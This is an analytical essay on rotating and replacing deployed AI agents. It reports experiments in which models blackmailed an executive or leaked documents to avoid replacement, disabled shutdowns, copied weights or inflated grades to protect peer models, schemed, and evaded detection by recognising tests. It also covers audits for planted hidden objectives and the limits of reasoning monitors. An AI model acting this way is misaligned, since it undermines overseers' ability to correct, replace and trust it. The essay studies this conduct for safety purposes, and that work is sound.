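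The origins can also combine. If a developer trains a new model on the logs of deployed agents, a habit stored in the agents' files could become a tendency in the new model's weights, where a memory wipe would not remove it.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

An operator that could find hidden objectives directly would depend less on replacement. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this by training a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective searched for it, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. In another contest that year, teams tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and talking to the models was not enough.

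Human teams are slow, and they cannot repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. Most of the published results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess to it. The auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

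| Auditor's tools, or type of model | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the best additional tool | 58.0% |
| Hardest group of models, average across tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. A related tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. Some models had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this behaviour, but when these models had to invent a user, they tended to choose someone from Anthropic. With that clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of these models.

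The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. In the hardest group, which learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved the auditor's results by more than about two percentage points. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best conversation-based methods.

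Real audits might do better or worse than these results. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor might find more, but an objective that emerged gradually during training may be harder to detect than one that researchers added in a short final stage. A company also cannot easily act on ten guesses when as many as nine are wrong. Newer techniques may help. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) exposed hidden behaviours, without using information about their triggers, by briefly training a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples. The technique has worked in controlled settings but has not yet been properly compared with other methods.

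### What a successor could prove

A new model could do such an audit when it takes over a post. It would start with its predecessor's logs and actions, which others can verify. It could show that a tool had stopped removing account numbers, or that the old agent had approved one supplier's exceptions twice as often as any other supplier's.

The old agent's motive is soft information, meaning it is hard to verify. A high approval rate for one supplier could result from a hidden preference, a misleading note in memory, or good service by the supplier. Sheshadri and colleagues observed a similar difficulty in their auditor, which often had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. Asking the old model to explain itself would help only if it answered honestly.

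Its written reasoning could also provide clues. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the fault lay in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when it lay in a tool, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it calls is faulty. Not every developer makes this reasoning available. Das and colleagues had to leave Grok 4.3 out of the analysis because its reasoning was encrypted and the summaries mostly repeated the task.

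Experiments can partly make up for the missing motive. If the old weights are still available, the successor could give the old model the same invoice under two suppliers' names. If the model consistently treated the two invoices differently, that would prove that the name matters, though not why. The company could also keep a frozen copy of the whole agent from its first day and run it and the later agent on the same cases, much as Das and colleagues compared their assistants with unchanged twins. If only the later agent favours the supplier, the preference came from something that changed during deployment. If both favour it, the cause was there from the start, in the weights or in the original instructions and files.

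That comparison needs an examiner that can identify the preference as a fault. A successor from the same family may share the preference and fail to flag the payments, even if it has no tendency to protect other models. A model from a different developer is a better choice, and it can examine the old agent without replacing it.

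## How models act when they expect to be replaced

An AI agent may have a goal, which can give it a stake in who takes over, even though, unlike a departing official, it has no savings or later career to think about.

Suppose the payments company tells its approving agent to get invoices paid on time. The agent gets 95% of them paid on time, then learns that it will be replaced by a more cautious model that will manage only 80%. If the agent has only this goal, it has a reason to avoid being replaced, even if it has no fear of being switched off. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all try to do it. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

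The argument has exceptions. If the successor would pay 97% of invoices on time, the same goal favours handing over. An agent whose goal ends with today's invoices gains nothing by staying on to pay tomorrow's, and one that puts the company's decisions above its own target has no reason to resist being replaced. How long the goal lasts does seem to matter. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested how readily five AI agents schemed, meaning they pursued a hidden aim while appearing to do their task. They sometimes schemed without any encouragement, but adding a long-term goal raised the rate sharply in all five.

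A competing explanation is that models resist replacement because they imitate what they have read. Their training text includes stories in which an AI fights to stay switched on, and a model in a similar situation may do the same. If so, its resistance to rotation should depend on how dramatic the situation looks, whereas a goal-driven model should resist more when it expects its successor to serve the goal badly, even if the replacement is announced in a routine way.

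### The threat of replacement at a fictional company

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Sixteen models from several developers each played Alex, an agent that read and sent a fictional company's email. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it that day with a model that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers closed off milder options, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop the replacement.

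Two variants tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In one, Alex had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. In the other, the company guaranteed that Alex would stay but moved away from Alex's goal, and Alex could leak confidential documents to a rival that shared that goal. The table shows how often some of the models took the harmful action in 100 runs of each version.

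| Model | Threat and conflict: blackmail | Threat only: blackmail | Conflict only: leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked documents in a single run.

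GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when its replacement would pursue the same goals, as the argument from goals predicts. Claude Opus 4 hardly changed, although an agent that cared only about results should have welcomed a better successor. Some models wrote that they doubted the successor had the same priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake, and a few declared that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, faulty reasoning, or suspicion of the set-up.

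Claude Opus 4 also leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, which included four pairs of opposites. The rate ranged from 84% when its goal was to protect individual autonomy to 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. An operator's instructions can therefore greatly change the model's behavior, but a simple prohibition did not stop the blackmail or leaks. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%.

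The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in real use, where the researchers knew of no such case at the time.

### Evidence that models follow a familiar story

In 500 further runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was a test before acting. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was merely playing along with an obvious fiction, since it should then have blackmailed more often when it thought the scenario was a test. The evidence is limited because what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The results also don't rule out that the model was following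 the pattern of a story without treating the situation as fictional.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour this version in *Teaching Claude Why*. They note that most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and they think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

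Models misbehave much less in less contrived scenarios. Elstner, summarising joint work on the Alignment Forum, reports that agents in four realistic settings almost never schemed to preserve themselves or gain resources. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to make agents more goal-directed could greatly raise the rates, but text taken from the prompts of working agents rarely did. In *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Many of these cases came from models playing a role or pursuing a goal too eagerly.

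The Next Web (2026) points out that blackmail harms the victim just as much if the AI was only playing a part. Whether it was playing a part still matters for prevention, because a developer can give a model better examples to follow.

### What later training changed

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training, then tested it on three fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misconduct and the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

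| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these explained examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct helped much less than training on examples that also gave the reasons for it. Training on conversations in which an AI gave advice was the most efficient, even though the AI in them faced no threat and took no action. The model trained this way also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct, so the training seems to have carried over to unfamiliar situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of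 misconduct by training models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training.

According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test, but a zero can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before Haiku 4.5, also did almost perfectly, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when researchers suppressed that recognition inside the model, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, and in situations very different from those, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

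Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only particular scenarios and cannot rule out harmful conduct in others. Lindsey, another Anthropic researcher, was more pessimistic about such training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training carries over further than other training. A developer can learn how far only by testing situations unlike those in the training.

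*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports other failures in newer models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An approving agent that would never blackmail the finance director could still help someone falsify an invoice.

Researchers may also find it harder to learn why a model acted as it did. Much of the evidence about models' motives in the 2025 experiments came from reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

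### Protecting other models from shutdown

An agent may also act on another agent's behalf. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by a team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz with seven models from six developers. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down, and nobody told it to prevent this.

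All seven models sometimes intervened. Some inflated the other model's grades, disabled the shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly. It refused the task as unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. It was one of the two production models that had trained on scenarios resembling Anthropic's blackmail test. Its refusal was honest, but it still obstructed a decision that was the company's to make.

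Models protected trusted partners most, but they also protected partners that had been uncooperative to some extent. Models could also protect themselves more when they had a partner. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another model was present, compared with 1% when it was alone.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, with models protecting better partners more. The size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original team also got different results from Gemini 3 Flash when it repeated its tests, possibly because Google had changed the service.

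The replication also tested whether the behaviour reflects loyalty among AIs. Four models graded either an AI agent that the company might shut down or a human employee it might fire, both with the same record of past cooperation. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, which fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague better than loyalty among AIs. The original team had suggested several possible explanations: role-playing, imitation of training data, a genuine motive to preserve others, and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Neither study could identify the cause.

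Larger models may be less prone to the behaviour. Across five sizes of Qwen3.5, protection tended to fall as size increased, though not steadily. More time to reason had no consistent effect. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

Critics have objected that the prompts in earlier self-preservation experiments stressed the importance of the agent's goal. Dawn Song, who led the original research on protecting other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the set-up did draw attention to the relationship between the two models, because the company's records rated the trust between them, from 2.1 out of 10 for a bad partner to 9.5 for a good one. Ordinary payment logs would not contain such a rating, although an agent's notes might describe a colleague as reliable.

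In the payments office, this matters most if the auditing agent's report decides whether the approving agent is replaced. The auditor may then grade leniently even if it has nothing to gain. A fixed replacement date removes this reason for leniency, because no grade can change the date. Changing partners may also help, since models did more for partners they trusted, but it would not remove the problem completely.

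### What an announced date might do

An agent can react to its replacement date only if it learns the date, perhaps from an email or a planning file. Anthropic's threat-only variant is the closest of these experiments to an ordinary upgrade, because the successor had the same priorities and performed better. Some models still blackmailed in most runs, but they had learned of a single, imminent replacement and had compromising information about the person responsible for it. The experiments compared a threat of replacement with no threat, so they do not show how a model would react to replacements that happen every quarter.

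Models could resist replacement less if it were routine. A planning file that records eight earlier handovers resembles a dramatic story less than an email announcing a shutdown at five o'clock does. The argument from goals also predicts little resistance to an ordinary rotation, because the successor normally receives the same instructions. It predicts more resistance from an agent removed for approving too many payments, because that agent has more reason to expect its successor to behave differently.

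However, more replacements mean more occasions for misconduct. If a company replaces its agents quarterly instead of yearly, misconduct falls overall only if each replacement is less than a quarter as likely to provoke it as a yearly one would be. A company that replaced 1,000 agents every quarter, with a one-in-1,000 chance of misconduct each time, would have four incidents a year on average. These might be clustered, since copies of one model could all react the same way.

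The company could keep the replacement date secret, but it would lose any benefit from advance notice. The loan officers in Argentina, for example, disclosed bad news because they expected a successor to find it. The experiments on models tested for misconduct, so they do not show whether a model would likewise correct its records before a handover.

### Commitments to retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the pledge in *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retirement. The company reports that Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers in a trial interview were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached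 to particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard protocol and published a trial support page.

Anthropic does not promise to act on every preference its models express, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. It departed from its usual practice by keeping the popular Claude Opus 3 available after retirement, but made no similar commitment for later models. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but the cost of offering models rises roughly in proportion to their number. A reader commenting on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* proposed the cheaper option of restarting old models from time to time.

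Anthropic made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests. A model that treats retirement as less final may have less reason to resist it. The other main reason was the potential risk that retirement harms the models themselves. Preserving the weights makes it possible to run a model again if people later conclude that it had interests worth protecting.

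The pledge's effect on behaviour should depend on why models resist being replaced. It could reassure a model that is trying to survive, but it offers little to one that is trying to serve American interests, since a model can't serve them while its weights are in storage. If a model is following a familiar story, the pledge might help by supplying a different one, in which retirement is orderly. It could also backfire. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, mentions the preservation of weights, and Kahn suggests this might give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is an important goal.

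A model's calm answers in a retirement interview do not establish how it would act if it could prevent its retirement. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believed, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The answers in an interview may therefore depend on how the interviewer phrases the questions.

A better test would give the same model the same opportunity for misconduct many times, varying only what it is told about its future. Researchers would tell it in some runs that the developer will keep its weights, in others that the developer will delete them, and in the rest nothing. They could also train two otherwise identical copies, only one of them on documents describing the pledge, to find out whether learning about the pledge in training has more effect than reading a sentence about it in an email.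 Both tests would need scenarios that the model does not recognise as tests.

Low rates of misconduct make such effects hard to detect. If a pledge halved misconduct from 50% to 25%, about 60 runs in each group would usually be enough to show it. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take nearly 5,000 runs in each group. The experiments on protecting other models are a more practical place to start, because some models still intervene often in them. Researchers could tell the grading model that the company will preserve the other model's weights and measure whether it then grades more honestly.

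## Dependence on a deployed model and the cost of removing it

A model can become hard to remove without doing anything to stay, because the people around it may arrange their work to suit it through a series of decisions that each make sense at the time. J. Edgar Hoover, by contrast, worked to keep control of the FBI, and some models in the shutdown experiments acted to prevent a replacement.

### How a payments office comes to rely on one model

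A company usually first becomes dependent on a model through the instructions written for it. Staff tell the approving agent what to do, see where it goes wrong, and reword the instructions until it does what they want. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, calls a prompt a behavioural specification, which a different model may interpret differently. A newer model might apply a rule more strictly, for example. One request often passes through several calls to the model, and the company has to test each of them again when the model changes. Its tests may also favour the old model. If staff built them from that model's answers, a better successor will fail wherever it corrects one of the old model's mistakes.

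The agent's memory also makes it harder for the company to switch developers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites Engels's 2016 argument that people who cannot take their data elsewhere lose bargaining power when a service changes its prices or terms. Even if the company can export the agent's memory files, another developer's system may search or organise them differently.

When a company uses a model to match invoices, the clerks who used to do it by hand move to other jobs, so the company cannot easily go back to working without a model. Managers may also require staff to use one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a US defence official said his team is not allowed to bring him work they haven't run through AI at least once.

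Contracts add to the dependence when a low price encourages customers to build their work around a model before they know what it will cost later. Anthropic offered Claude to US agencies for $1 per user, and in September it extended the deal to 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

Users can also become attached to a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

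*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. Some users had given their companion a name and felt that it could not exist on another model. Others were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Among 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. The sample of 31 posts is small, but the pattern suggests a company may meet less resistance if it lets people try the new model before removing the old one.

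OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, about six months after its first attempt. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March and found that the protest peaked around this date. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth and customisation users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among the paying customers who could select it.

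Few protesters were looking for a substitute. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, while 28% of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was equivalent. Both studies show that a vocal minority can delay a model's removal, but neither shows how common such attachment is, because they cover only people who cared enough to use the hashtag, and Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts.

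*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training that rewards the model for pleasing users could be enough to cause this, even if the model has no wish to survive. People are unlikely to grieve for an agent that approves invoices, but they may still oppose its removal if they have learned to use it well.

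### Removing Claude from US agencies

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had refused such limits. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months to do so.

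Some agencies changed models within days. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reports that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by the following Monday. But The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated, and OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT just over two weeks earlier.

The Pentagon took much longer. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude there, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the models was simple. But any replacement needed security approval, and staff had to learn how to use it. The military reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war after the order (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal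 Ban*).

The original deadline was 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how a memo in March moved it to 2 September and another on 2 April moved it to 29 September. Administration took up much of this time. The Air Force took 49 days after the April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, when more than half of the 180 days had passed. Contractors then had to find every use of Claude, including any in software they had bought from other companies.

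Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's report on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The process had taken about seven months. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

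Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, because another developer can take the lead at any time. The Pentagon now uses models from several suppliers. Michael also said that users of Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, however, and had reason to present the change as a success.

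Staff may also be worse at catching errors for a while after each rotation. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about people trusting Claude's replacement too much at first. Experienced users know which of Claude's answers need checking, but a new model makes different mistakes.

### What breaks when the version changes

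Even switching to a newer version from the same developer can break things that worked before. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

The average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. The score then fell by 3.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, almost entirely because of small formatting errors. Under a more tolerant scoring rule, it fell by only 0.04 points. A person might not notice these errors, but payment software that expects a date in a specific format could reject the answer.

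Going back to the old version can do more harm than the upgrade did. On difficult mathematics questions, GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 17% and worse on 6%. A company that returned to GPT-5.4 would fix the 6% but lose the improvement on the 17%. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search, reverting after a successful upgrade could likewise break considerably more correct judgements than upgrading had.

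In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that developers made 82% of them after the old model's shutdown date. Not all of this software had failed, since some of it was no longer in use and some changes only tidied up old code. But some failures went unnoticed. In one application, the error-handling code hid the loss of the model, and the program identified every dog as a golden retriever.

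The work required depended on how much the developers had built around the model. The table gives medians for the 3,931 changes that Kim could examine file by file.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 5 | 63 |
| Model that searches stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Model with additional training for the task | 14 | 693 |

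Counting lines of code leaves out much of the cost of replacing a model, such as testing the new one and retraining staff. Only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned a set of tests, so many developers may not have known whether the new model did the job as well as the old one.

### Does regular switching keep the ability to switch?

Advocates of routine rotation could argue that an organisation stays good at changing models by doing it often. Staff would keep their instructions up to date, discover forgotten uses of the old model, and know whom to ask for approval. The Pentagon had to work out much of this under a deadline.

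Kim's results suggest that experiencing repeated retirements does little by itself to make developers prepare. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes came after the shutdown date, both the first time and at later retirements. The median delay after shutdown did fall from 45 days to 22, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement in preparation. Longer notice was more clearly associated with early action. Developers made 89% of the changes away from Anthropic's models after shutdown, usually following about two months' notice. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, only about 13% of the changes came after shutdown. Leaving that service required more rewriting, which may also have encouraged planning.

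Practice at changing models seems more useful when an organisation records what it learns. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt to a new model the first time. Tursio then built a set of test tasks and a written guide to adjusting prompts, which reduced the work to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own method, and some model changes may have been easier than others.

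A company that rotates between model versions from one developer practises only some of the steps it would need to take to leave that developer.

| Source of dependence | New version from the same developer | Model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests | Staff revise them, often lightly | Staff may have to rewrite them |
| Memory | Usually stays in the same system | Staff have to export and convert it |
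| Knowledge of the model's faults | Partly out of date | Mostly out of date |
| Contract and security approval | Usually stay the same | The company needs new ones |
| Supplier's bargaining power | Stays the same | Falls if the other model can take over |

Most developers in Kim's study never practised switching suppliers, the harder change. Among those who named the new model, 8% moved to a different supplier and 16% added a second supplier while keeping the first. Kim describes model retirement as a "forced upgrade funnel". Software designed to work with several suppliers made replacing a model a smaller change but not a more timely one, so having it does not prove that a company is ready to switch.

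Rotating between developers tests that readiness directly, but it takes a lot of work. At Tursio's faster rate of two weeks per change, switching every quarter would take eight weeks a year, about as long as one unprepared change. In terms of time alone, quarterly rotation would be worthwhile only if the company otherwise faced an unprepared change about once a year. Moving between developers probably takes longer than Tursio's figure suggests. The company would also have to keep two sets of instructions, tests and approvals in working order while both suppliers kept releasing new versions.

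A cheaper arrangement is to give a second developer's model all the invoices for one week a year and a random tenth of them the rest of the time. The company would still pay to maintain two systems, but it would avoid most of the disruption of full rotation. The selection should be random because handling only easy invoices would not test whether the model can take over the difficult ones. If collusion is also a concern, the company may still need to move agents more often.

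### Who can afford frequent handovers

Frequent changes may strengthen the largest suppliers. If a supplier spends $60,000 preparing its model for a new customer and then earns $10,000 a month, it makes $180,000 on a two-year contract but loses $30,000 on a three-month one. A large supplier can absorb that loss or spread the cost of conversion tools and security approval over many customers. A small one may not bid, much as few audit firms can take on a multinational client. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than with a small newcomer.

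Rotation could also help a smaller supplier by guaranteeing it a turn that would otherwise go to the incumbent. This is more likely if the customer pays for the handover and keeps its instructions, tests and memory in formats that any supplier can use. Even then, the effect on competition is uncertain. Engels, whom Wu cites on lock-in, argues that the effect of data portability depends on market structure.

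### What to write down before a model leaves

The payments office can preserve much of what it has learned. It should keep a list of every place it uses the model, including in software it buys, and record the reason for each instruction. A rule to check the currency twice may exist only because the old model confused US and Canadian dollars, and without that record nobody will know whether the new model needs the rule.

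Test cases are also worth keeping if people have checked the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding cases that show a model's typical behaviour, so that staff notice when that behaviour changes. The office could include invoices the old model got wrong and the extra checks staff added to catch its mistakes.

Notes in the memory files should include their evidence, such as the invoices that show how late a supplier's corrections usually arrive, so that the new agent can check each claim itself. An instruction never to check a supplier's invoices should not pass to the new agent.

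Some knowledge will disappear anyway. Experienced staff may sense that an answer is wrong without being able to say why, and that sense may not work on a new model. Clerks also lose the ability to process invoices by hand if they never use it, however good the written guide is. The office could preserve that skill by having them process a small sample by hand each month, which would also give it correct answers for testing the next model.

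## Replacing on a schedule or on suspicion

Good notes and test cases make a handover cheaper, but the payments company still has to decide when to replace its model. Replacing it often takes money and staff time, but waiting longer gives an unnoticed fault more time to do damage.

### How often to replace an agent

Suppose that an agent develops a fault with probability h each month, that the fault costs L per month until the company replaces the agent, and that each handover costs c. If the company replaces the agent every T months, it pays c/T per month for handovers. The chance that a fault arises between two replacements is about hT, provided hT is small. On average the fault starts halfway through, so it lasts T/2 months and costs LT/2. The expected loss over the T months is therefore hT × LT/2, or hLT/2 per month, and the total monthly cost is roughly

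c/T + hLT/2.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(hL)).

The table uses h = 0.02, L = 100 and c = 50, with costs in thousands of dollars. The best interval is √50, or about seven months.

| Months between replacements | Monthly cost of handovers | Monthly cost of unnoticed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 51.0 |
| 3.5 | 14.3 | 3.5 | 17.8 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
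| 12 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| 14 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 17.6 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only about a quarter, so rough estimates are good enough. That helps because h is hard to estimate when some faults go unnoticed.

The formula assumes that every replacement removes the fault. If only half of them do, a fault lasts one extra interval on average. The best interval then falls to about four months, and the monthly cost rises to about 24. If every successor has the same fault, the company pays for handovers at any interval without stopping the loss. If a fault survives a replacement, the company should therefore find out why before replacing agents more often.

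### Restarting machines that look healthy

Computer scientists face a similar choice when they protect online services from attack. Several machines run the same service and compare results, so that one machine's wrong answers do not reach the user. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including mislead the others. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, built the first system for tolerating Byzantine faults that regularly restarts and repairs its machines, whether or not they seem faulty. They argued that waiting for signs of a fault was unsafe, because a machine under an attacker's control can appear to work properly while the attacker takes over others.

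The system gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of its machines are faulty, so four machines can tolerate one fault and seven can tolerate two. With regular repairs, this limit applies only to the period in which all the machines can be repaired, rather than to the system's whole lifetime. Engineers call this period the window of vulnerability. Castro and Liskov achieved windows of two to ten minutes with little delay to users.

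Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each of four machines in each window. Without repairs, the chance that the attacker controls at least two of them after 100 windows is 86%. If repairs clean all four machines at the start of each window, the chance that the attacker ever controls two at once is 6%. But if the machines share a flaw that gives the attacker a 1% chance per window of taking over all four together, the chance that this happens at least once is 63%, even with the repairs.

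In a longer article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, Castro and Liskov write that there is "little benefit" in using several machines if their failures are strongly correlated. They suggest giving the machines different software, configurations, and administrators. An operator whose agents are all copies of one model has the same problem of correlated failures.

Restarting an AI agent also repairs less than restarting one of these machines. A recovering machine compares its stored data with the other machines' copies and replaces anything corrupt. The approving agent's memory may have no independent copy, and reloading the agent's weights brings back any fault that came from training. The company could have several models from different developers vote on each payment, but this would multiply its running costs.

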